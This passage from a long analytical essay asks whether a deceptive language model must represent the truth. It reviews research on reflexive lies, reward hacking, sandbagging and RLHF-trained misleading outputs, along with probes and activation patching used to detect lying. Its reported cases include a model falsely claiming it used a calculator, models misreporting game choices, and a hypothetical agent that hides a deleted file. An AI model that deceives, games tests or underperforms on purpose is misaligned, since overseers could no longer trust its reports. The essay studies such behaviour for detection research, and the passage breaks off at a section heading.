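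The truth may still play some part in a rehearsed lie. Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues (2003), in *Neural correlates of different types of deception*, scanned people's brains while they told either rehearsed lies that fitted a coherent story or spontaneous lies that didn't. Spontaneous lies produced more activity in the anterior cingulate, which researchers associate with monitoring conflict. This fits the idea that a memorised lie competes less with the truth. Rehearsed lies produced more activity in the right anterior frontal cortex. But both kinds also produced more activity than truth-telling in several of the same regions. The scans can't show whether this shared activity had anything to do with the concealed truth.

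The human results make it plausible that lies learned in different ways also work differently inside a model. A detector built on one kind of lie might then miss another. Human response times, however, have no direct equivalent in a model. A standard language model passes every token through the same layers whether its answer is true or false, so a one-word lie takes no longer than a one-word truth. Any extra work lying requires would have to show up in the activations or in reasoning the model writes out before answering.

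The participants in these experiments knew what they had really done and knew that the answer they practised was a lie. Fine-tuning, however, can train a model to give a false answer even if the model has never knowingly told that lie. A model's reflex could therefore be even less connected to the truth than a rehearsed human lie is.

### When the listener asks something new

A natural objection is that a reflex fails when someone asks a question it wasn't trained for. Human liars have this problem too. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, a paper on practised lies, describes a study in which Vrij and colleagues gave liars and truth-tellers unexpected requests, such as drawing the layout of a place. The liars found these harder, and 80% of the participants could be classified correctly from their answers.

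The model that denies knowing Welsh could fail even more plainly, by translating "good morning" when asked. The developer could add translation requests to the training, but then someone could show the model a Welsh poem and ask what it is about, or put a Welsh instruction in an English document and see whether the model follows it. Each repair covers one more kind of question, and eventually it may be easier for the network to learn a general rule, such as behaving like someone who knows no Welsh, than to store another set of responses. To follow that rule, it has to recognise Welsh wherever it appears and work out which replies would reveal that it knows the language. Smith and colleagues allow that fine-tuning might sometimes produce a real deceptive strategy instead of a hard-coded reflex, though they would want careful evidence in any given case.

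Varied questioning therefore pushes a deceiver towards tracking what it hides. But this makes representing the truth necessary only for a system that keeps up a deception through questions it could not have rehearsed, and even then not for every answer. The agent that deleted the sales file needs the truth to account for the missing 40 megabytes, but it could still answer a routine "Did you delete anything important?" with a stock "No". Someone who read its activations only during that denial might find no trace of the file. They would do better to read them while the agent answers a question it can't have anticipated.

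The reply fails when a lie has to work only once. If a model falsely denies a dangerous ability on a fixed test and nobody asks a second question, the denial does harm whether or not the model used an internal representation of the truth to produce it.

Smith and colleagues worry less about reflexive falsehoods than about strategic deception, because developers can often measure a reflex and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might notice the measurement and behave well until it ends. They also warn that a detector could catch every strategic lie and still miss reflexes. If so, a probe's failure to detect anything in a model trained to deny a single fact doesn't show whether the probe would catch a model that had to reason about its lies.

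## The case that deception needs no belief at all

The model that falsely denies knowing Welsh has the knowledge it denies, but a system can deceive without even that. It may be indifferent to the truth, or training may have selected outputs that fool people. It may also believe its own falsehood, or describe its own workings without any access to them. A detector that searches such a system for a concealed truth will not find one, because the system has none.

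### Indifference to the truth

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar cares what the truth is because he has to lead his listener away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true, like a student bluffing through an essay on a book he hasn't read. But the bullshitter does try to hide what he is doing. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt on this point: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

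The post takes its title from a 2024 paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They argue that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so can't intend to tell the truth, or intends to produce text that passes for human. Either way, its output is at least "soft" bullshit, meaning text produced without concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires trying to mislead people about one's agenda, which they are less sure ChatGPT can do.

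This argument is too quick. A system built to produce likely text may still track the truth as a means to that end, as Levinstein and Herrmann argue. Researchers can measure whether a particular model's claims depend on its beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose an index for this:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between whether a model asserts or denies a statement and the probability it gives that statement when asked separately. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. A liar who does the reverse has an *r* of −0.99 and the same index, because a liar's claims depend on the truth as much as an honest speaker's do. If the model asserts the first and last statements and denies the other two, *r* is 0 and the index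 is 1.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The researchers compared a small Meta model before and after this kind of training, with user satisfaction as the reward. The model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. Its private product information listed the cheapest item as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or didn't mention the feature.

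| What the model's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

On the original test scenarios, the index rose by 0.285. When the information was missing, the model had no truth to conceal, so its claims fit the idea of belief-free deception well, but when the product lacked the feature, the model had the truth in its prompt. Liang and colleagues found that training had mostly loosened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims, and had changed the beliefs themselves less. The link didn't disappear, since the trained model still claimed the feature 30 percentage points less often when the product lacked it than when the product had it. Because they measured belief with a separate multiple-choice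 question, their results don't show whether the truth was active while the model made its false claims.

Anthropic researchers found a purer case in 2025, when they traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to each word of its answers. When the model had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed only a guess, with no sign of a real calculation. The researchers caution that their method misses some of what a model computes. If the trace missed no calculation here, the model had no correct cosine to conceal. But it was in a position to know that its claim about the calculator was false, and it might have represented the fact that it had no calculator.

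### Signals that pay

Some female fireflies prey on males of other species. When a male flashes, the predator answers with the mating signal of his own species and eats him when he arrives. She doesn't need any beliefs about what he will think.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains such cases without mentioning minds. A signal carries information by changing the probabilities of different states of the world. It misleads when it raises the probability of a state that doesn't hold, and it deceives when it does so systematically, in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Suppose a male firefly has a 5% chance of finding a mate in any given patch of grass and a 5% chance of finding a predator. If mates always answer his flash and predators answer half the time, an answer raises the chance of a mate to 67%. If the answer came from a predator, it has misled him. Following such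 signals may still be worth the risk, but if predators become too common, males that ignore the signals will leave more offspring and the deception will stop working.

Training can select misleading outputs in much the same way. Suppose a model sometimes answers a hard question wrongly, and raters approve 30% of its hesitant wrong answers but 60% of its confident ones. Each round of training makes answers like the approved ones more likely, so confident errors become more common. This can happen even if the model never represents them as errors.

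*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) adapts a definition that the animal researcher Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver responds appropriately to a signal's usual meaning, that meaning is false on this occasion, and the sender benefits. Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models on simple two-player games, including Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose A or B and then sent a message to the other player, who chose next. If the model wins on a match and has picked A, it gains when the other player acts as if it picked B.

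All 18 models misreported their choices in at least some conditions. They generally did so more often when it could increase their reward than when all the rewards were zero or the other player had already chosen. Models that did better on reasoning tests also tended to misreport more. The definition doesn't mention belief, but these results are a poor example of deception without belief. The model's real choice is in its input when it writes the false message, and a strategic deceiver would respond to incentives in the same way.

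### Speakers with nothing to hide

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them to deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through nerves or visible effort. Someone who believes the falsehood shows no such signs, so natural selection might favour self-deception over skilled lying.

A similar pressure could arise in training. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever a probe classifies one of its statements as false, while customers continue to reward the false statements. The model could become honest and lose the customers' reward, or it could keep making false statements and change its activations so that the probe no longer detects them. It could also come to represent the falsehoods as true, in which case the probe would be classifying its beliefs correctly.

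Trivers allowed, however, that a self-deceiver may still hold the true information outside consciousness. If a model did something comparable, a probe might find the truth in a part of the network that its answers didn't draw on. The probe would find less in a model that avoided learning the truth. Suppose a company rewards agents for reporting that a clean-up went well. An agent that checks the deletion log will sometimes have to report a mistake, while one that never looks can sincerely report that all is well. Training would then favour agents that don't look. The manager would end up with a false belief about the sales file even though the agent hadn't lied.

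A model may also describe itself without having access to the relevant facts. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

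The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. The system that writes the explanation need not have any information about the system that adds. The explanation is false, but the model probably wasn't contradicting a belief about how it adds, because it seems to have had none.

### Models trained on approval

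In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes models more misleading when nobody intends it to. They used two small models. The first received a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models that imitated human judgements. The second wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

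They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge what the models produced before and after training, using 250 questions per task. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training barely improved accuracy, but people approved more of the outputs. On the stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. One program by the trained model passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, down from 58.3% before training, yet it passed every test its human judge wrote.

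Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had worked on planted deception in a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe uses the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?" It had detected the sleeper agent's flawed code with an AUROC of 0.993. On the outputs of the model trained for approval, it did little better than chance, and the results were still close to chance after the researchers replaced the probe with a small neural network and tuned the settings.

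Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this apparently strong evidence that a model can learn to mislead without any readable sign of deception. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

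The researchers then reran one of the two story settings with full stories, a newer model and reasoning written out before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern still didn't return. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose prompts had also cut off the end of the problem description about 30% of the time.

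These flaws make the experiment much weaker evidence about how companies' training normally turns out. They also make the story task a clearer example of deception without belief, because a model that never saw the relevant passage could hardly have a contrary belief about it. The programming model may also have lacked a contrary belief, since passing two easy tests doesn't require knowing whether a program would pass the rest. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, no probe could separate them by finding a concealed truth. The probe may also have failed because a contrast based on whether an AI is helpful has little to do with bad code or bad arguments.

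### A signal that accompanies cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by stealing an answer key. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates cover a wide range of behaviour, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory, and some of it may not have deceived anyone.

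Goodfire's researchers used simple made-up code examples to find an internal signal of reward hacking. They averaged the activations for contrasting sets of examples and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then searched internet text for passages whose activations pointed most strongly in this direction. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another described an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Since neither passage is code, the direction probably doesn't just mark a style of programming. Probes for the signal caught reward hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning missed, and they also worked well on data outside their training set.

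Wen and colleagues' probe was meant to detect wrong outputs, and their models may not have known which outputs were wrong. Goodfire's probe was meant to detect how a model was approaching its task, and an agent that reasons about hidden tests has evidence of its approach in the text it has just written. Goodfire also built its probe from examples much closer to the behaviour it wanted to detect, and its models were far more capable. Because the studies differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters most, but it seems most likely to be what the models could have known.

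Goodfire's signal also concerns what the model is doing, rather than a separate fact it is concealing. What the model is doing is the only thing Frankfurt's bullshitter must hide. A model with no belief about whether its program works might still represent that it is gaming a test, so a probe for gaming could catch it where a probe for truth would fail. However, the signal may accompany hacking without driving it, and an accompanying signal is not enough to justify the word "know" in Goodfire's title.

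### Whether this counts as deception

One reply is that none of this is strictly deception. The traditional definition requires a contrary belief, and neither the firefly nor the agent that never checks its log has one.

This is correct about the meaning of the word, but it makes the claim that a *liar* must represent the truth less useful. Even if a perfect lie detector did not flag the claims the shopping assistant made about products it had no information on, customers would still be misled into buying phones without 5G.

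The reply is stronger as a demand to separate deception from honest error. Every model is sometimes convincingly wrong, and calling all such errors deception would make the word meaningless. The distinction depends on whether a system misleads people because misleading them has been rewarded. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct instead of looking correct, and when these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that weaknesses in the approval reward had made the errors more convincing, although flaws in the story task limit what can be concluded from it.

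We have no comparable evidence about why Claude explained its addition of 36 and 59 the way it did. People may have preferred tidy explanations during training, or the model may be repeating how textbooks explain sums. Unless people's preferences shaped the explanation, it is closer to an honest mistake than to deception.

### Whether ordinary tests can catch it

The other reply is that deception without belief matters less for safety because developers can find it by watching what a model does. Smith and colleagues think this is true of flattery, as it is of reflexes, even though flattery may reinforce delusions in vulnerable users.

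Some results support this. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models play both parts in conversations, such as one between a house seller and a buyer. They measured how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the true features of the house, regardless of what the seller believed. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures they tried. Across eight models, about 26% of turns were deceptive even when the instructions seemed harmless. Training a model against the measure reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* likewise argues that a probe adds little when the output itself reveals the hack. The hacks that emerged in its author's experiments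 were often lazy and obvious.

In all these cases, someone could check the output against the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues gave their automated judge the real features of the house. Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs that training had shaped to win approval. These people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's and wrote slightly more tests, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Developers who check a few outputs by hand could be fooled in the same way. Ordinary tests therefore work well against deception without belief where there is an answer key, but much less well where human judgement is the only check.

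Activations may help in such cases even if the model has no strategy to uncover. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) argue in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* that reward hacking is hard to detect from final outputs alone, and they look for signs of it in a model's activations as it writes.

Invented explanations can be even harder to test from outside. In another version of the cosine problem, a user told Claude what answer to expect, and the model worked backwards to find steps that led to it. Changing the suggested answer revealed this, because the model's reasoning changed to match. In the addition problem, however, 36 plus 59 is 95 by either method, so checking the answer can't reveal that the model never carried the 1.

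## How much of the truth a false statement needs

A model that works out the truth in order to avoid it gives answers that depend on the truth, unlike a model that gives the same denial whatever the truth is. Information theory provides a way to measure this dependence from a model's answers, and a minimum for how much information about the truth the model must contain.

### Counting in bits

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among *n* equally likely possibilities has log₂ *n* bits, so four possibilities have two. If some possibilities are more likely than others, the uncertainty *H* is the average of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the possibility that turns out to be true. If an agent makes a mistake on one job in ten, the uncertainty about whether it made one on a given job is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9),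 or about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

*I*(truth; message) = *H*(truth) − *H*(truth | message)

The last term is the uncertainty about the truth that remains after hearing the message. The formula assumes that the listener knows the speaker's habits and can therefore learn as much from a reliable liar as from an honest speaker.

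Now suppose that the message depends on the truth only through the speaker's internal state. Anything else that affects the message, such as the random choice of a token, must have nothing to do with the truth. Then:

*I*(truth; message) ≤ *I*(truth; state)

This is the data-processing inequality. To see why it holds, imagine an observer who sees both the state and the message. The observer's total information about the truth is the same whichever of the two comes first:

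*I*(truth; state) + *I*(truth; message | state) = *I*(truth; message) + *I*(truth; state | message)

Each term with a bar is the information about the truth that the state or the message adds when the other is already known. By assumption, the message adds nothing once the state is known, so that term is zero. The last term can't be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. The state must therefore carry at least as much information about the truth as the message does.

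For a language model, the assumption holds if "state" means the activations from which the program calculates next-token probabilities. It can fail for a single part of the network, since the truth might reach the answer by another route. When the assumption holds, the inequality proves that a system must encode whatever it uses, which is one premise of the argument that a liar must keep track of the truth.

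### Lying in a quiz

Suppose a model answers fifty yes-or-no questions, on which "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and gets every one wrong. The probability of doing this by guessing is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 in 10¹⁶. A listener who knows that the model is always wrong can find the right answer by reversing each one it gives. Each answer therefore removes the listener's one bit of uncertainty, as an honest answer would, and the model's internal state must contain at least one bit of information about the right answer.

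This shows that the answers depend on the truth, but not that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A model that had learned every fact backwards would get the same score by answering sincerely.

A lie needs less information about the truth when there are more possible answers. Suppose each question has four equally likely answers and the model always picks at random among the three wrong ones. The listener starts with two bits of uncertainty and can rule out only the answer given, which leaves log₂ 3 bits. The lie therefore carries 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.415 bits, of information about the truth, compared with two bits for a true answer. With a thousand equally likely answers, such a lie carries only log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits.

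| Equally likely answers | Bits in a true answer | Bits in a random false answer | Chance that a blind guess is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.415 | 75% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 99.9% |

If someone asks for a three-digit code, a model can name a number without consulting the real code and will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Consulting the real code would only keep the model from naming it by accident. The model can also use more of the truth than it needs to lie. If it always names the number after the real one, a listener who knows this can recover the code, so the false answer contains all 9.97 bits of information in the code.

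### Scores below chance

Psychologists use the same reasoning to test people who say they can't remember a crime. Someone with no memory of the crime should get about half of the two-choice questions about it right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer right is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them.

Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes a man who said he had no memory of stabbing his girlfriend. Forensic scientists reconstructed the stabbing from physical evidence, and nobody told him the details. Ten psychologists who didn't know the answers tried 25 two-choice questions about the stabbing, and five of the questions were removed because their two answers weren't equally plausible. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong. Someone guessing would get at least 14 wrong 5.8% of the time.

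Someone with genuine amnesia would have a 5.8% chance of such a score. Jelicic wrongly concludes from this that there was less than a 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. That chance also depends on how common false claims are. Suppose half of all feigners would score this badly. If half of all such claims are false, the chance that this one was genuine is about 10%. If only one in ten is false, it is about 51%. (The case against him also included a questionnaire designed to detect feigned symptoms, on which he scored far above the cut-off.) The same caution applies to a model that scores a little below chance on a short test.

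The test also misses many feigners. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that it catches 40% to 60% of them and correctly passes about 95% of people with a genuine impairment. About 40% of feigners say they avoided the right answers, but 45% to 50% say they mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing.

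To study the people who mix their answers, Orthey and colleagues asked students with normal colour vision to pretend to be red-green colour-blind. In the standard version of the test, 37 of them had to pick the green square from a red and green pair 100 times. The number of correct answers didn't distinguish them from simulated guessers (AUROC 0.53), even though they could see the colours. The inequality therefore sets only a minimum on how much of the truth a speaker contains, and the speaker may contain far more.

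These students did leave a weaker trace. People who try to be random switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Counting the switches gave an AUROC of 0.69.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small language models, using ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. When told to "deliberately underperform", none of the models scored below the 10% expected from guessing in any subject. Two of them mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Meta's Llama 3 8B, got worse, but largely by choosing option E or F for 58% of its answers. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

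When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, the two that had ignored the earlier instruction could avoid right answers, with Alibaba's Qwen scoring as low as 2.4% and Microsoft's Phi as low as 3.0%. Llama still never fell below chance. These models are small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, so much more capable models may well behave differently. But the experiment shows that a model can do badly on purpose, or at least on instruction, without selectively avoiding the right answers.

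An ordinary wrong answer can't show whether a model is hiding the right one or never had it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looks for the hidden answer in the model's activations and recovers it 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

### Denying everything, and denying only the worst

An agent can issue a stock denial without any information about the truth. Suppose an agent is at fault on one job in ten and reports "Nothing went wrong" after every job. A listener who knows this has 0.47 bits of uncertainty both before and after the report, so the report carries zero bits, even though one report in ten is false. The inequality therefore doesn't constrain the agent's internal state, and the agent might have a record of every mistake or might never have checked for any.

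Now suppose the agent confesses small faults and denies large ones. Out of every 100 jobs, 90 go well, 8 end in a small fault and 2 end in a large one. The agent confesses 8 times and reports that nothing went wrong the other 92 times. These reports carry 0.40 bits each on average, so the agent's state must contain at least that much information.

An agent that admits small faults but denies large ones doesn't have to track both whether it made a mistake and how serious the mistake was. It gives the same report after a large fault as after a faultless job, so it only has to tell small faults apart from everything else. When it denies a large fault, its state could be identical to its state after a faultless job. The argument's premise that a selective liar must distinguish the cases in which the truth would hurt it is therefore too strong.

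An agent that can recognise small faults will probably recognise large ones by the same means, since it would take unusual training to produce one that couldn't. But this is a guess about what networks learn easily, and the inequality doesn't imply it.

The agent does have to distinguish large faults if it acts differently after them, as the agent that deleted the sales file did when it opposed restoring the backup. If an agent opposes restoring a backup after every large fault and at no other time, its words and actions together distinguish all three kinds of job. They then carry 0.54 bits, the full uncertainty about what happened, so the agent's state must contain all 0.54 bits.

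### When the question already fixes the answer

Applying any of this to questions of general knowledge raises a serious problem. A hippopotamus's diet doesn't change from one conversation to the next, so the question "Is the hippopotamus a herbivore?" determines its answer. Any internal state that identifies the question therefore contains the answer, in Shannon's sense, whether or not the model knows anything about hippos.

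Activations do identify the question. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in models of the standard design, whose training starts from random numbers, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same activations at the last token. They also found no match among about five billion pairs of prompts, and reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

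Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is true of information about the prompt, but it is little help to someone looking for a concealed truth. If a prompt contains a 600-digit number and asks whether its smallest prime factor ends in 7, the activations contain the answer in Shannon's sense even if the model cannot factor the number.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had reached a similar conclusion about grammar. A model computes its activations from a sentence, so they contain at most as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, and exactly as much if the sentence can be reconstructed from them. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues suggest studying how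 easily a probe can extract the information, though they don't offer a way to measure this.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do offer one. Shannon's definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They replace this with an observer who can use only a limited set of methods, *V*:

usable information = *H*ᵥ(truth) − *H*ᵥ(truth | state)

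Here *H*ᵥ is again an average of log₂(1/*p*), but *p* is now the probability that the best method in *V* gives to the right answer. Suppose *V* contains only simple probes and the questions are yes-or-no. At an early layer, the best probe may give the right answer a probability of 0.5 every time, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the best probe at a later layer gives it a probability of 0.9 every time, the usable information is 1 − log₂(1/0.9), or 0.85 bits. Both layers contain the full bit of Shannon information.

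Computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the original, so the encrypted and decrypted versions contain the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. But a reader can use only the decrypted version. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the short rules of each game already determined everything it worked out.

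A model that computes what hippos eat turns a question into an answer it can use, much as decryption turns ciphertext into readable text. If the model contains an active trace of the truth, that trace consists of usable information.

### Which lies need the truth

A model that reliably avoids the right answers to hard, unfamiliar questions must have worked those answers out, or done something equivalent. Someone who knows that the model avoids right answers can learn something useful from its false ones that the questions alone don't reveal. Avoiding the right answers to familiar questions just as reliably would be much weaker evidence, because the model could have memorized a false answer to each during training.

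Even for the unfamiliar questions, the calculation guarantees little that would help someone build a lie detector. The last step from activations to token probabilities is simple, so whatever separates "yes" from "no" has to be in a simple form by then. A probe could detect that a model which always lies is about to say "no", but anyone who knew that it always lies could get the truth by reversing its answer. To detect lies from a model whose habits are unknown, a probe needs information about the truth beyond what the answer carries, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that there is any. Experiments have found that models often do contain more information than their answers reveal, though no theorem requires this. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answers to questions that models had got wrong.

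The argument applies best to an agent whose cover-up changes with the facts, like the one that has to account for exactly 40 missing megabytes. It doesn't apply to stock denials, and it hardly applies to false answers drawn at random from a large set. It is also weaker than it looks for a model that hides dangerous knowledge on a test, which is one of the cases that worries safety researchers most. Such a model can look ignorant by guessing, so it has no reason to score below chance. To fail questions about biological weapons and pass the rest, it has to recognise which questions are about biological weapons, but it doesn't have to work out the answers to them.

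## Whether lying models work out the true answer first

No theorem settles whether a model that falsely answers "carnivore" has first worked out the true answer, "herbivore", so researchers have looked at what happens inside models before they lie. They have mostly studied small open models that they told to lie. In these models, the right answer often appears partway through the network, before the false one.

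### Three ways to look inside

Researchers can train a separate probe on each layer to find where the truth becomes readable. On true-or-false questions, an honest model answers "true" to true statements, so a probe trained on honest answers might have learned to detect either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. Running the same probe on lies shows which one it learned. Suppose a model told to lie reads "The hippopotamus is a herbivore" and is about to answer "false". A probe that detects the truth will still classify the statement as true, while one that detects the coming answer will classify it as false.

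Another method, the logit lens, decodes the model's provisional answer at each layer. After its last layer, a model rescales its activations and multiplies them by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to the activations *h* of an earlier layer:

scores = *W* · rescaled(*h*)

Applying a model's last step directly to a middle layer gives roughly the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Failing to find the truth this way is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the middle layer may hold it in a form that the last step can't decode.

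Both methods show only what an observer can extract from the model, not what the model uses. To learn what it uses, researchers have to intervene on its activations, either by setting some to zero or by overwriting them with activations from a run on another prompt (called patching). If the answer changes, it depended on those activations.

If researchers patch activations from an honest run into a lying one and the model then tells the truth, the patch may have supplied the true answer. Zeroing activations adds no outside information, so if the right answer comes back, the model must have computed it while processing the prompt that told it to lie.

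### Early evidence from the middle layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens on models that were copying mistakes. They showed each model up to 40 labelled examples of a task, then asked it to label a new item. In some prompts they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labelling every vegetable a "sport", and the models tended to copy the swap.

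In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the provisional answers were about equally accurate after right and wrong examples until layer 13. From then on, accuracy kept rising after right examples and fell after wrong ones. Across 14 tasks, GPT-J labelled 65.5% of items correctly after right examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. Zeroing everything beyond layer 16 raised the second figure to 47.7%. The later layers were therefore overwriting some correct answers, but removing them recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, and the gain was much smaller in two other models. These models were also continuing a pattern, not following an instruction to lie.

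Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, explicitly told Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to lie about easy true-or-false statements. The model got over 95% right with the best honest prompts and often under 5% with the best lying prompts. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained on honest answers were about 90% accurate at telling true statements from false ones when the model lied. After about layer 23, many were right as little as 10% of the time. A probe that is wrong nine times in ten still separates true statements from false ones but labels them backwards, as it would if it were detecting the answer the model was about to give.

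Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then reverses the estimate around layers 19 to 23. When they copied the attention outputs of those five layers from an honest run into a lying run, accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. Copying only the 46 most important attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism), 0.9% of the total, raised it to 83%. Copying the same heads from a lying run into an honest one cut accuracy from 96% to under 20%.

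Those heads help determine whether the model lies. But the copied activations came from a run in which the model was about to tell the truth, so the patching doesn't show that the lying run represented the truth. The probes are better evidence that it did.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make errors instead of asking them to. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when an addition prompt contained Bob, a model would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

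They then trained probes on Alice's prompts, tested them on Bob's, and measured how much of the distance from Bob's answers to the truth each probe covered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method then reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

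These probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, their outputs sometimes matched Bob's answers instead of the truth. The model still represented the truth in those layers, but apparently in a different form. A new probe trained on the right answers to Bob's prompts recovered it from the final layer almost as well as it could be recovered on Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867).

Some of Bob's mistakes depend on the truth, because a model has to add the numbers to recognise a sum whose first digit is one too high. But when the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's answer depends only on whether the city lies east of Greenwich. In the harder test, the best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on this task. This is good evidence that a model can work out the truth even when it doesn't need the truth to give its false answer. The same network also had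 to answer Alice correctly, though, so its training encouraged it to keep working out the truth.

### When a probe knows better than the model

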